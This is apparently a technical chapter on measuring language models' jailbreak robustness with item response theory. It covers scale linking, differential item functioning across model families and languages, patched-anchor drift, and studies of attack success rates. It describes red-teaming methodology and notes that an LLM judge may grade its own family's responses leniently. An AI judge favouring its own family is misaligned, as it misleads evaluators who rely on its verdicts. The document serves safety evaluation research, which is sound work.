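A θ value means little to most readers, even when it is linked correctly. Ho and colleagues make the same point about their capability scale, on which GPT-5 scores about 2.6. They suggest using the gap between two familiar models as a unit, so that o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. Testers could describe robustness in the same way, but most people who follow jailbreak research are more used to attack success rates.

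A tester can convert θ into the success rate expected on a fixed reference suite, even if the model never faced that suite:

Expected success rate = (1/n) Σ_j [1 − σ(a_j(θ* − b_j))]

Here n is the number of attacks in the reference suite, and a_j and b_j are the parameters of attack j on the old scale. This is the "true score" that Cook and Eignor use to convert exam results, except that it counts failures instead of correct answers.

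The model from the mean-sigma example has θ = 0.6 on the new scale and θ* = 2.0 on the old one. Suppose the reference suite has 100 attacks, each with a discrimination of 1.

| Number of attacks | Difficulty (b) | Expected success rate at θ* = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −1 | 4.7% |
| 25 | 0 | 11.9% |
| 25 | 1 | 26.9% |
| 25 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 100 | Whole suite | 23.4% |

The tester would report an expected success rate of about 23%. Using the unconverted value of 0.6 would have given 48%. With a standard error of 0.30 on the old scale, the 95% interval for θ* runs from about 1.4 to 2.6, corresponding to success rates of 33% and 15%. Uncertainty in A and B would widen this range.

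The result is an expected rate, not a prediction of the exact count. If the tester ran the reference suite once, chance alone would typically move the observed rate by about four percentage points. The rate also depends on the chosen suite, so the report has to name the suite's version, judge and number of attempts. Testers should publish θ* as well, because near 0% or 100% a difference of a full logit barely changes the rate. On this suite, for example, models with θ* of 7 and 8 would have expected success rates of 0.3% and 0.1%.

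Testers must also decide how many digits to report. For exams, Vařejková and colleagues treat a difference between two conversions as meaningful if it exceeds half a reported score point. For success rates rounded to whole percentages, the equivalent threshold is half a percentage point, or about 0.03 logits for the model in the example. Even under ideal conditions, the link through five shared models had a standard error of 0.13 logits, enough to move the reported rate by about two percentage points.

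## Attacks that work differently across model families

Every link in the previous section relies on attacks or models that behave consistently across the two suites. An anchor attack, for example, has to be equally strong against any two models with the same robustness. This condition fails when an attack is harder for one group of models to resist than for another at equal θ, which is called differential item functioning (DIF). The groups are often model families, whose members come from one developer or lineage and share data, weights or training methods.

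Suppose models from family F resist an attack 80% of the time, and models from family G with the same θ resist it 50% of the time. Their log-odds of resisting are 1.39 and 0, so the attack is 1.39 logits stronger against G. If this gap is the same at every level of robustness, the DIF is uniform. Models two logits more robust would then resist the attack 97% of the time in F and 88% in G.

DIF is non-uniform if the gap between the families changes with θ, which happens when the attack's discrimination differs between them. Suppose the attack has difficulty b = 0 for both families, but discrimination a = 1.5 for F and 0.5 for G. Models from F then resist more often than models from G at θ = 1 (82% against 62%), but less often at θ = −1 (18% against 38%).

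A family can resist an attack more often without showing DIF, because its models may be more robust in general and so have a higher θ. Stanford University's *Intervention*, another chapter of the textbook on AI measurement, separates the two cases with a counterfactual question: would a model with this θ have had a different chance of resisting the attack if it had belonged to the other family?

DIF makes comparisons depend on the choice of attacks again. Suppose a suite has 100 attacks, all with b = 0 for F, but 20 of them are 1.39 logits stronger against G. A model from F with θ = 0 should resist 50. An equally robust model from G should resist 44, and a Rasch fit would put it at −0.24 instead of 0. If 60 of the attacks were stronger by this amount, the model from G should resist 32 and score −0.75. Running more attacks in the same proportions would make the score more precise but would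 not correct this bias.

### Why jailbreaks invite DIF

Attackers often develop a prompt against one model, so it fits the weaknesses of that model and its close relatives. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, models from the same training run shared weaknesses that equally robust models from other runs lacked. A bank of prompts tuned on one open-weight family could therefore make that family look less robust than prompts tuned on another family would.

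Defences can make particular attacks harder against one family than against others. A developer who trains a model on published jailbreak templates weakens those templates against its own family, perhaps without improving the model's resistance to other attacks. A filter can have the same effect. For example, a filter for improbable text stops attacks that append a fixed string much more often than it stops fluent ones, so a family that always runs behind such a filter would show DIF on the fixed-string attacks.

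Judges can add DIF too, since a language model may grade responses from its own family more leniently. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their judge, then had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro regrade responses from three models. Only GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate rose under both other judges, by 3.1 and 1.3 percentage points. The rates for a Grok model and a DeepSeek model rose under Claude and fell under Gemini. This pattern would appear if GPT-5.2 were lenient towards OpenAI models, but results from one OpenAI model are too little evidence to establish that.

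### Testing an attack

All DIF tests compare models from different families that are about equally robust. The Mantel-Haenszel test uses the number of attacks each model resisted as a stand-in for θ. It sorts the models into groups with similar scores and compares the families within each group. Here is an example with 40 models and one attack:

| Score on the suite | F resists | G resists | Odds ratio |
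|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 |
| High | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 |

To combine the groups, the tester multiplies F's successes by G's failures in each group, divides by the number of models in the group and adds up the results. The tester then does the same with F's failures and G's successes, and divides the first total by the second:

(5 × 8/20 + 8 × 5/20) / (5 × 2/20 + 2 × 5/20) = 4

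The gap in the first example is 1.39, the logarithm of 4. With 40 models, even a gap this large narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF, because a family's advantage at high scores may cancel its disadvantage at low ones. Logistic regression can detect both kinds. With S for a model's score and G equal to 1 for family G and 0 for family F, it fits

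log-odds of resisting = c_0 + c_1S + c_2G + c_3SG

If c_3 is zero, c_2 measures uniform DIF. If c_3 isn't zero, the gap changes with the score, so the DIF is non-uniform.

Lord's chi-square test works with IRT parameters instead of scores. The tester calibrates the attack separately in each family, puts both calibrations on one scale and checks whether the parameters differ by more than their standard errors allow. For difficulty alone, the statistic is

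χ² = (b_G − b_F)² / (SE_G² + SE_F²)

The usual version also compares the discriminations. With ten models per family, each difficulty has a standard error of at least 0.63, so a gap of 1.39 logits gives a χ² of at most about 2.4, below the 3.84 needed for significance. Each family would need about 16 models for a gap of this size to reach significance even half the time. Large banks also produce false positives, since a 5% test would flag about 50 of 1,000 fair attacks by chance.

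The score that these tests use for matching may itself include attacks with DIF. Testers therefore often purify it:

1. Test every attack, using the score on the whole suite.
2. Remove the flagged attacks from the score.
3. Test every attack again, using the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list of flagged attacks stops changing.

The attacks that remain in the score can serve as anchors between the families.

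### A shift that no test can detect

Purification can't remove a deeper circularity. Suppose the log-odds that a model from G resists an attack are θ − b − d, where d is the attack's extra strength against G. If a tester adds the same amount to θ for every model in G and to d for every attack, no predicted probability changes. Here are two descriptions of the same results on five attacks:

| Attack | d if G is as robust as F on average | d if G is 0.8 logits less robust |
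|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the first description, the families are equally robust and two attacks are unusually strong against G. In the second, G is less robust and three attacks are unusually weak against it. Collecting more responses can't show which description is correct, because both fit any data equally well.

The tester has to make an assumption. If the tester knows that attack 1 is fair, the first description must be right. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls the problem ill-posed without such knowledge, and suggests assuming that only a few items have DIF. That assumption also favours the first description, which needs two unfair attacks instead of three. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, points out that this replaces an assumption about one anchor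 with an assumption about all the items together.

A third option is to make claims only about pairs of attacks. Bechger and Maris showed in 2015 that relative difficulties don't depend on the choice of description. In both columns of the table, attack 4's difficulty exceeds attack 1's by 0.8 logits more for G than for F. But we can't tell from this comparison which of the two attacks is unusual. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) adds that these pairwise methods don't give a valid test of whether a particular item is fair, and that wrongly chosen anchors lead to more false alarms and make real DIF harder to detect.

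The assumption that few items are unfair is risky for jailbreaks. Suppose a developer trains its models on 60 of the 100 templates in a public suite, which makes each of those 60 templates one logit weaker against them. A method that minimizes the number of unfair attacks would classify the 60 as fair, estimate that the model family had become one logit more robust, and flag the 40 untouched templates as unusually strong against it. A judge that is equally lenient towards one family on every attack would cause no detectable DIF and would only raise that family's θ.

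Testers therefore need evidence about the anchors that doesn't come from the table of verdicts. For example, they could use attacks that were written after all the models finished training and weren't tuned on any of the families, and have people check the verdicts.

### Related models are not independent respondents

DIF tests treat each model as independent evidence about its family, but the evidence from related models partly overlaps. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations came from 16 base models. Two configurations of the same base model differed in θ by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 for configurations of different base models with similar attack success rates. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in θ that lies between base models, was 0.997. The 61 configurations therefore provide about as much information on how robustness varies between models as 16 configurations,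 one per base model.

The main results held in a refit with one configuration per base model. The rankings correlated at 0.993, and the share of models that were weakest in English was 37.5% instead of 36.1%. But even the 16 base models aren't independent, because they come from five developers: six from Google, four from xAI, three from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from DeepSeek. A test for DIF between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would compare two base models with three, far too few for any of the tests above.

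Open-weight models have a similar problem, since many are fine-tuned or merged versions of others. To limit this, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, capped the number of models that any one owner could contribute to a family, ranked only one model per owner and family, and never used an owner's models both to select items and to test the selection. As a further check, they excluded models whose names marked them as merged, distilled or otherwise derived from others. Jailbreak testers could adopt all these precautions, though few have enough models to split between selection and testing.

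### One prompt in ten languages

The fullest DIF analysis of jailbreaks compares languages as well as models. MultiJail contains 315 requests in ten languages, and the same models respond to every version. Zhang and colleagues extended the 2PL to separate five influences on whether a response is safe:

P(resist) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)])

θ is the model's robustness in English and b is the prompt's difficulty in English. δ is the change in this model's robustness in another language, γ is the general difficulty of that language, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in that language. δ, γ and τ are all zero in English. τ is the DIF term, and a positive value means the translated prompt is a stronger attack than the other terms predict.

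The same circularity occurs here, because raising γ by one and lowering every τ in that language by one leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues fixed the scale with two assumptions. First, they chose 40 anchor prompts and gave them a prior that kept τ close to zero. To choose them, they discarded prompts with a safe-response rate below 5% or above 95%, then kept the 40 with the lowest average χ² on Lord's test between English and the other languages. Second, they gave τ a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values towards zero but leaves a few large ones almost unchanged.

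Ordinary purification had not worked, because no prompt was invariant across all ten languages once the extreme prompts were removed. The Mantel-Haenszel test did little better, with too few usable responses to give a result in about 32% of the combinations of prompt and language. Logistic regression only partly supported the anchors. It found less DIF in them than in the remaining candidates, but still flagged the average anchor for non-uniform DIF in three of the nine other languages.

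Zhang and colleagues also simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF, and counted how many of those ended up among the 40 anchors:

| Prompts with DIF | Shifts balanced in both directions | Shifts resembling the real data | All shifts in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

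The method worked very well when the shifts were balanced. When half the prompts shifted in the same direction, it did worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. The third column is weaker evidence than it appears to be, because its shifts come from the original fit and therefore depend on the anchors the simulation is meant to check. The researchers acknowledge this.

### Families that are weakest in English

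Attacks succeeded most often in English on 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from xAI's Grok family, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. Attacks on the Grok models succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The difference was larger for the eight Grok configurations without reasoning (35.4% and 18.8%) than for the eight with it (10.0% and 6.8%). Earlier studies had suggested that models are less safe in languages with little training data. OpenAI's models often followed this pattern, with their highest attack success rates in Swahili or Javanese.

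An English-only suite would therefore make Grok look worse relative to OpenAI's models than a Swahili suite would. The δ term can account for this, but only if the tester runs each model in each language and compares models by θ + δ instead of θ.

The result didn't depend much on using English as the reference. With any other language as the reference, 19 to 22 configurations were still weakest in English. The second prompt set, XSafety, also had 22 such configurations, out of 53, but eight more OpenAI configurations joined the list and eight Grok configurations left it. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the reversal isn't limited to Grok on one benchmark. It also means that a family's weakest language can change with the prompts, so testers shouldn't carry over a fixed language correction for each family from one suite to another.

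Javanese (44% of non-anchor prompts) and Swahili (34%) had the largest shares of prompts that were harder to resist than their English versions, even after allowing for the language as a whole. The largest τ, 8.6, was for a request about stealing a car. The Bengali version of that request also had a very high τ, but a mistranslation had turned it into a question about warming up a car, so a model that helped with it might have done nothing wrong. Native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the most extreme prompts they checked, although translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

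Cultural differences explained some of the rest. Among 30 extreme prompts with perfect translations, native speakers found 12 that referred to something foreign to the target culture or lost some of their harmful tone. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, includes prompts written for the local culture, which exposed more failures than prompts translated from English.

In that benchmark, prompts in African languages mainly increased deflections, which are responses that are neither harmful nor refusals. A model will look robust in those languages if the judge counts deflections as safe, but weak if only refusals count. Some of the apparent DIF between languages may therefore come from how the judge scores deflections.

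Another 2026 study, *Same Model, Different Weakness*, compared jailbreaks in US English and Mexican Spanish. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant model and Pixtral Large the most vulnerable, with GPT-5 and Qwen Omni in between. The previous generation of these model families ranked in the same order. Choice of prompt accounted for more of the variation than choice of model. The stable average ranking is encouraging for a common scale, but the study found that English results are not an adequate substitute for Spanish results.

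### Predicting an unseen family

If attacks worked completely differently on each model family, results from some families would not help predict results for the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiding part of their data and predicting it from the rest. The table shows each method's AUC, the chance that it rates a random safe response as more likely to be safe than a random unsafe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The lookup method predicts safety from the share of safe responses that other models gave to the same prompt in the same language.

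| Hidden data | IRT with τ | IRT without τ | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the responses | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| One whole family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

IRT was better than the lookup at filling gaps in the table and predicting a new language, but worse at predicting a new model family. The researchers explain that hiding a whole family removes the responses that would place it on the scale. IRT then adds little beyond the difficulty of each prompt in each language, which the lookup takes directly from the data.

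The lookup reached an AUC of 0.863 without a single response from the new family, which means that much of an attack's strength carries over from one developer to another. But the comparison is a poor guide to how testers would use a common scale, because they would run at least some attacks on the new family before scoring it. A more useful experiment would give IRT and a rival method 20 or 50 responses from the new family and compare their predictions for the rest.

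The equation also has no term for a prompt that is unusually strong against one family. δ covers a family's weakness in a whole language, and τ covers a prompt's behaviour in a language across all models. Testing whether a particular jailbreak works unusually well against Grok would require another term.

### How common DIF is in translated tests

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, measured DIF in two translated capability tests. They ran 102 models on 250 mathematics questions in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 knowledge questions in seven. They fitted the Rasch model separately in each language and used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks changed least between languages as anchors.

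On average, 48.3% of the mathematics questions had significant DIF relative to English, with a mean shift of 1.14 logits. For the knowledge questions, the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 logits. Swahili had the highest rate on the knowledge test (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on the mathematics test (63%). These effects are large, given that translation should affect arithmetic less than most material.

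They also make it harder to assume that DIF is rare. When about half the questions shift, the choice of anchors determines which half looks unfair. In the simulations above, this seriously distorted the results when most of the shifts went in one direction. Dhar and colleagues report the average size of the shifts but not how evenly they split between the two directions, so it is hard to judge how much this affects their percentages.

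Difficulties agreed across languages much better than discriminations. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), the 2PL's difficulties for the mathematics questions scored 0.53 and its discriminations 0.19. Short tests of knowledge questions chosen in one language also worked better in another when they were chosen using the Rasch model rather than the 2PL. For language models held out of the fit, the median rank correlation with the full test was 0.88 using the Rasch model and 0.78 using the 2PL. This supports using the Rasch model for comparisons between groups, even if the 2PL fits better within each group. All the language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and no one has repeated the analysis with jailbreaks.

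### Close rankings between families

DIF in individual items may matter little if it averages out over a test. Zheng and Yang examined this on five capability benchmarks with open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They proceeded as follows:

1. Split the models' owners into two halves.
2. In one half, fit an equation with many dimensions of ability and no information about families.
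3. Estimate how far each family still departs from the equation's predictions on each item.
4. Keep the half of the items with the smallest differences between families, balanced by topic and difficulty. Repeat steps 2 to 4 three times to purify the selection.
5. Score the models in the other half on these items, then swap the halves.

The overall rankings hardly changed. Kendall's rank correlation between the full benchmark and the low-DIF items was 0.90 to 0.95, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. The picture was very different for pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other:

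| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The random items matched the low-DIF items in number, topic balance and difficulty balance, so the last column estimates the effect of shortening the test alone. On MMLU-Pro, the order of two nearly tied models on the full benchmark predicted their order on low-DIF items barely better than chance. Only WinoGrande had no more reversals than random selection produced.

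Family differences explain only part of the effect. In the four affected benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also swapped places about ten percentage points more often on low-DIF items than on random items, so low-DIF items must differ from the others in some further way. Pairs from different families showed an extra effect of 6.7 to 18.0 points. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, and two language models that compared high-DIF items with matched controls found no reliable difference in content.

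These benchmarks measure capability, but close scores are common in safety tests too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, attacks succeeded 2.9% to 3.0% of the time against DeepSeek's configurations and 2.3% to 4.4% against Anthropic's. Before ranking two developers with scores this close, a tester should check that the order stays the same without the high-DIF attacks.

### Finding patterns without naming families

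All these tests require the tester to decide in advance which models belong together. The latent space item response model instead places every model and every item on a map and adds the distance between them to the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = θ − b − distance

Two models with the same θ can then do well on different items, depending on which items lie close to each model. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fitted this equation to the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard.

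On several tasks, questions clustered by their correct answer. In one yes-or-no task, BgGPT got all 122 "yes" questions right and all 128 "no" questions wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their accuracies were almost equal, at 49% and 51%, but neither is much evidence of reasoning.

Luo and colleagues then added a term for each model's tendency to do better when a particular answer was correct. Two models that differed by only 14 correct answers ranked 97th and 814th when their scores excluded this term, and 344th and 396th when their scores included it.

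The second ranking isn't necessarily better. In a separate experiment with 17 models, the researchers compared rankings based on answer labels such as A or B with a ranking based on the full text of the answers. The correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after they corrected for the models' tendencies. They conclude that what a test's score includes must depend on the test's intended use.

A jailbreak suite with only harmful requests would not show the most obvious pattern of this kind, a general readiness to refuse. If the suite also included harmless requests, the map could separate models that are merely cautious from those that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The map might also reveal families of attacks that nobody had thought to define. But it needs two coordinates for every item and every model in addition to θ and b, which is a lot to estimate from a typical jailbreak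 panel.

### DIF or a second trait

One objection to the whole approach is that DIF may only reflect a second trait that the equation leaves out. Suppose resisting a fictional attack depends on both general robustness, θ, and a separate skill at recognising harm in fiction, s, so that the log-odds of resisting are θ + s − b. If the average s is 1.39 higher for models from F than for models from G at the same θ, every fictional attack will show a gap of about 1.39 logits between the families. An equation that included both traits would remove this gap. On this view, the attacks are fair, and the gap appears because the tester measured only one of the two traits.

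If a second trait causes the gap between families, the gap should appear on many similar attacks, and models within each family should also differ on them. If instead one developer has trained against a single template, the gap should appear only on that template and its near-copies.

Zheng and Yang provide the best evidence that extra traits don't explain all DIF. Some family effects remained after they allowed for 8 to 128 dimensions. When they estimated these effects separately in each half of the owners, the fifth of items with the highest DIF overlapped by 31.5% to 38.5%, compared with 20% by chance. They caution that their adjustment may have missed some differences in ability. In Zhang and colleagues' data, language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so most of the variation was specific to particular prompts in particular languages.

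For a tester, the better description is the one that predicts new results with fewer parameters. This favours adding a trait when many similar attacks show the same gap, and a DIF term when the gap is isolated.

### Dropping, modelling or keeping an attack

Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning*, a tutorial on the standard tests for DIF, describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for bias. Truong and Koyejo ask when DIF is a flaw to fix and when it reflects a real difference that a benchmark should capture. Exam boards have a strong reason to remove questions that put one group of equally able pupils at a disadvantage. A security tester has less reason to remove an attack that works unusually well on one model, because a real attacker targeting that model would choose it.

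Whether to keep an attack that shows DIF should depend on the cause. A tester should repair or drop the attack when the fault lies in the test, such as a mistranslated request or a judge that misclassifies one family's style of refusal. If the verdicts are right and the model did help with something harmful, dropping the attack would hide a weakness. Zheng and Yang likewise warn that low-DIF items don't define a better measure and that their results don't justify removing the other items.

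An attack with DIF can stay in the suite and count towards a model's score, but testers should not use it as an anchor to link panels. If the attack is 1.39 logits stronger against G and the second panel contains more models from G, part of that extra strength will appear as lower robustness in the second panel.

Instead of dropping the attack or keeping a single b for it, the tester can give it a separate b for each family, while the anchors keep one b for all families. In the suite from the beginning of this section, where 20 of the 100 attacks are stronger against G, both models would then get θ = 0. Their expected attack success rates on the whole suite would still be 50% for the model from F and 56% for the model from G. A tester can report both rates, along with the 20 attacks that cause the difference.

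This only works if most of the attacks, or at least a trusted set of anchors, have the same difficulty for every family. If every attack had a separate b for each family, the families' scales would not be connected. Estimating separate difficulties also requires several independent models per family. With only two or three, it is safer to send the attacks suspected of differing to each model many times and report the results for that model, without attributing them to the family.

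## How well links hold as attacks and models change

Differences between model families can distort a comparison even when every model faces the same attacks in the same week. Keeping a scale valid for years is harder because testers add attacks, developers train against the old ones, and new models may be more robust than any in the original panel. When attacks are added, fixed-parameter calibration keeps the old items' values and estimates only the new ones. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from capability tests, which are not adversarial.

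### Adding new tests to an old scale

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains* (2026), tested fixed-parameter calibration on two collections of results. One covers 395 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The other covers 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. For each collection they proceeded as follows:

1. Fit a 2PL with several abilities to one dataset, using the responses of reference models.
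2. Group items with similar parameters and keep the most typical item of each group as an anchor.
3. Add another dataset, estimating its items while the old anchors keep their values, and choose anchors from it too.
4. Give a new model all the anchors so far, and predict its accuracy on the dataset just added.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next dataset, in random order.

With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error stayed about the same as the chain grew. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and full results for different numbers of anchors per dataset.

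| Method | Leaderboard, 25 | Leaderboard, 100 | MMLU, 10 | MMLU, 25 | MMLU, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Concurrent calibration | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Fixed-parameter calibration | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Keeping the old values was almost as accurate as refitting everything, and refitting took more work with each added dataset. Anchors had a clear advantage over random items on the leaderboard, but on MMLU that advantage had disappeared by 25 items per subject. Errors were much larger when Habba and colleagues chose the most discriminating items as anchors instead of typical ones.

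The number of reference models needed could be a problem for jailbreak testers. On the leaderboard, errors were unstable with 25 models and the method became reliable only at about 100, although 25 were enough on MMLU.

These results are weaker evidence for linking than they appear. Each new model had already answered anchor questions from a dataset before Habba and colleagues predicted its results on that dataset. The low error therefore shows that a scale can absorb new datasets without degrading, but not that a score from old questions alone predicts results on new ones. The study also only simulated the passage of time, by varying the order in which existing datasets were added.

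*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) calibrated 519 questions on 287 runs of a company's data-analysis agent, collected over 28 days. It then kept the item values fixed for 287 runs from the next 24 days, while developers continued to change the agent. With 200 adaptively chosen questions, the predicted pass rate was off by 1.03 percentage points using a 2PL model with several abilities and 1.37 using the Rasch model. Randomly chosen questions gave an error of 1.79 points. The item values held up well, but the test covered only a few weeks, and no one was attacking the agent.

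### A difficulty scale for harmful requests

The closest test on attacks is Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. It has separate scales for harmful requests, over-refusal, instructions with constraints, and sycophancy (giving in to a user who insists on a wrong answer). For each scale, they made 500 items, each a plain request with up to three techniques added to make it harder. A panel of nine models (three Qwen, three Gemma, two Mistral and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1) responded to each item up to 40 times.

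Wang and colleagues kept an item only if at least one panel model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 293 harmful-request items. They fitted the Rasch model to these and froze the difficulties as anchors for later models.

To check the anchors, they removed one panel model at a time, refitted the difficulties on the other eight and aligned the scales. They also simulated data that fit the Rasch model, to see how much the difficulties would shift from sampling error alone. All figures are in logits.

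| Measure | Harmful requests | All four scales |
|---|---|---|
| Median change in difficulty | 0.115 | 0.080 to 0.123 |
| The same, in simulated data | 0.035 | 0.029 to 0.035 |
| Change exceeded by 5% of difficulties | 0.438 | 0.343 to 0.519 |
| Largest change in a removed model's score | 0.034 | 0.030 to 0.082 |

The difficulties moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as expected by chance, so they depend on the choice of panel more than they should under the Rasch model. The scores of the removed models barely changed, because shifts in hundreds of items mostly cancel out. Shifts would cancel less completely in a small set of anchors. On each scale, at least one item moved by more than ten logits, and one such item among 20 anchors would shift a link based on average difficulty by half a logit.

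Removing one model is also a mild test, as it was for the small panels of Sun and colleagues. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the scale would hold for a completely different panel of models.

### Models beyond the panel's range

A more demanding test scored five models from families outside the panel on each of the four scales. In seven of the 20 cases, the new model scored outside the panel's range. Three of the seven were on harmful requests, where the panel's scores ranged from −0.76 to 1.05 and the new models scored 1.78, 2.19 and 3.60. All five were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so a well-defended commercial system could easily score even further outside the range.

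Scores beyond the range are fragile because few anchors are strong enough to challenge the model. Falcon-H1R-7B had the highest score on harmful requests, 3.60, based on all 293 anchors. A short adaptive test of the same model gave 4.91.

Wang and colleagues therefore extend the scale when a model falls outside it:

1. Search for about 50 items that the new model passes roughly half the time.
2. Run these items on the nine panel models, 40 times each.
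3. Hold the panel's robustness scores fixed and estimate the new items' difficulties.
4. Score the new model again on the old and new items together.

They completed this for six of the seven cases.

| Model and scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmful requests | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | 2.19 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | 1.78 | 1.79 |
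| Falcon-H1R-7B, over-refusal | −2.20 | −2.22 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, constrained instructions | 1.38 | 1.76 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sycophancy | 3.13 | 2.96 |

Four scores moved by less than 0.2 logits, and the other two moved by more than 0.3. Falcon's extended score on harmful requests changed by about ten times its reported standard error of 0.03. That standard error is calculated as if the item difficulties were exact, but they are inexact far from the panel.

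For example, Falcon should resist an attack with b = 3.28 half the time. Under the Rasch model, the most robust model on the panel would resist it about 10% of the time and the other eight about 3% each. In 360 trials the panel would produce only about 14 safe responses, and the estimate of b would depend entirely on them. If the judge mislabeled 3% of unsafe responses as safe, the count would rise to about 24, the attack would look roughly 0.6 logits weaker than it is, and Falcon's score on it would fall by the same amount. Weak models that fail to follow an attack and give harmless answers by accident would have a similar effect.

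The new items also come from a search against the model they will measure. Wang and colleagues ran the same search on each panel model, then calibrated the resulting items without that model's results. For harmful requests, the Rasch model predicted that models would resist the items found against them 60% of the time on average, but they resisted only about half. So an attack found by searching against one model tends to be somewhat stronger against it than against others. This, too, would make an extended score too low. Falcon's score fell, but the two phi models' scores hardly changed, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

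*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a suite from an industry consortium, does not allow models used to create or tune the attacks to be tested with them, which would prevent this bias. A tester extending a scale could follow this rule by searching for attacks against a different model of similar robustness. Adding that model to the panel would also provide more than a handful of safe responses for calibrating strong attacks.

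### A patched anchor

Parameter drift is a change in an item's difficulty, b, over time. Jailbreaks are especially prone to it because developers can train new models to refuse a published attack, which lowers its b for those models. For example, developers might have patched one of three anchors that link an old Rasch scale to a new one.

| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Old minus new |
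|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 (patched) | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

The two untouched anchors show that the tester should add 0.5 to every score on the new scale. But the average of the three differences is 1.17, so a link based on averages overstates every new model's robustness by 0.67 logits. In general, if a share f of the anchors has become d logits weaker, the error is f × d.

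The patch causes an even larger error in a 2PL link because it also distorts the unit of the scale. With the mean-sigma formulas, these anchors give A = 1.73 and B = 2.02. A new model of average robustness would be placed at 2.02 on the old scale instead of 0.5.

The new models do resist the third attack better, but it is a mistake to credit them with the same improvement against all other attacks. Patches also bias the links in the same direction, whereas sampling errors vary in direction and partly cancel. Over five successive links, independent random errors of 0.13 logits add up to about 0.29, while a bias of 0.3 logits in each link adds up to 1.5.

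### Whether published jailbreaks lose their force

Several studies suggest that jailbreak attacks tend to be less effective against newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published methods against 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell for newer models, most clearly within a model family. Larger models could still be more vulnerable to elaborate attacks, because they were better at following the attacks' instructions. The attack in *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) was much less effective against GPT-5.6 Sol than against the models tested in May, before disclosure and later model updates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that attacks from several years ago may not reach their published success rates on newer models.

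Attacks often keep working for some time after they are published. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models. Twenty of the attacks succeeded at least half the time against six or more models, and the strongest succeeded more than 90% of the time against as many as eight.

An attack's success rate can fall without drift. If new models are more robust, every attack succeeds less often while its difficulty, b, stays the same. Selection can also produce a decline. The MLCommons team chose the attack settings with the highest success rates on the models it evaluated. Some of those settings will have done well by chance or because they suited those particular models, so they should do worse on new models even if nobody patches against them.

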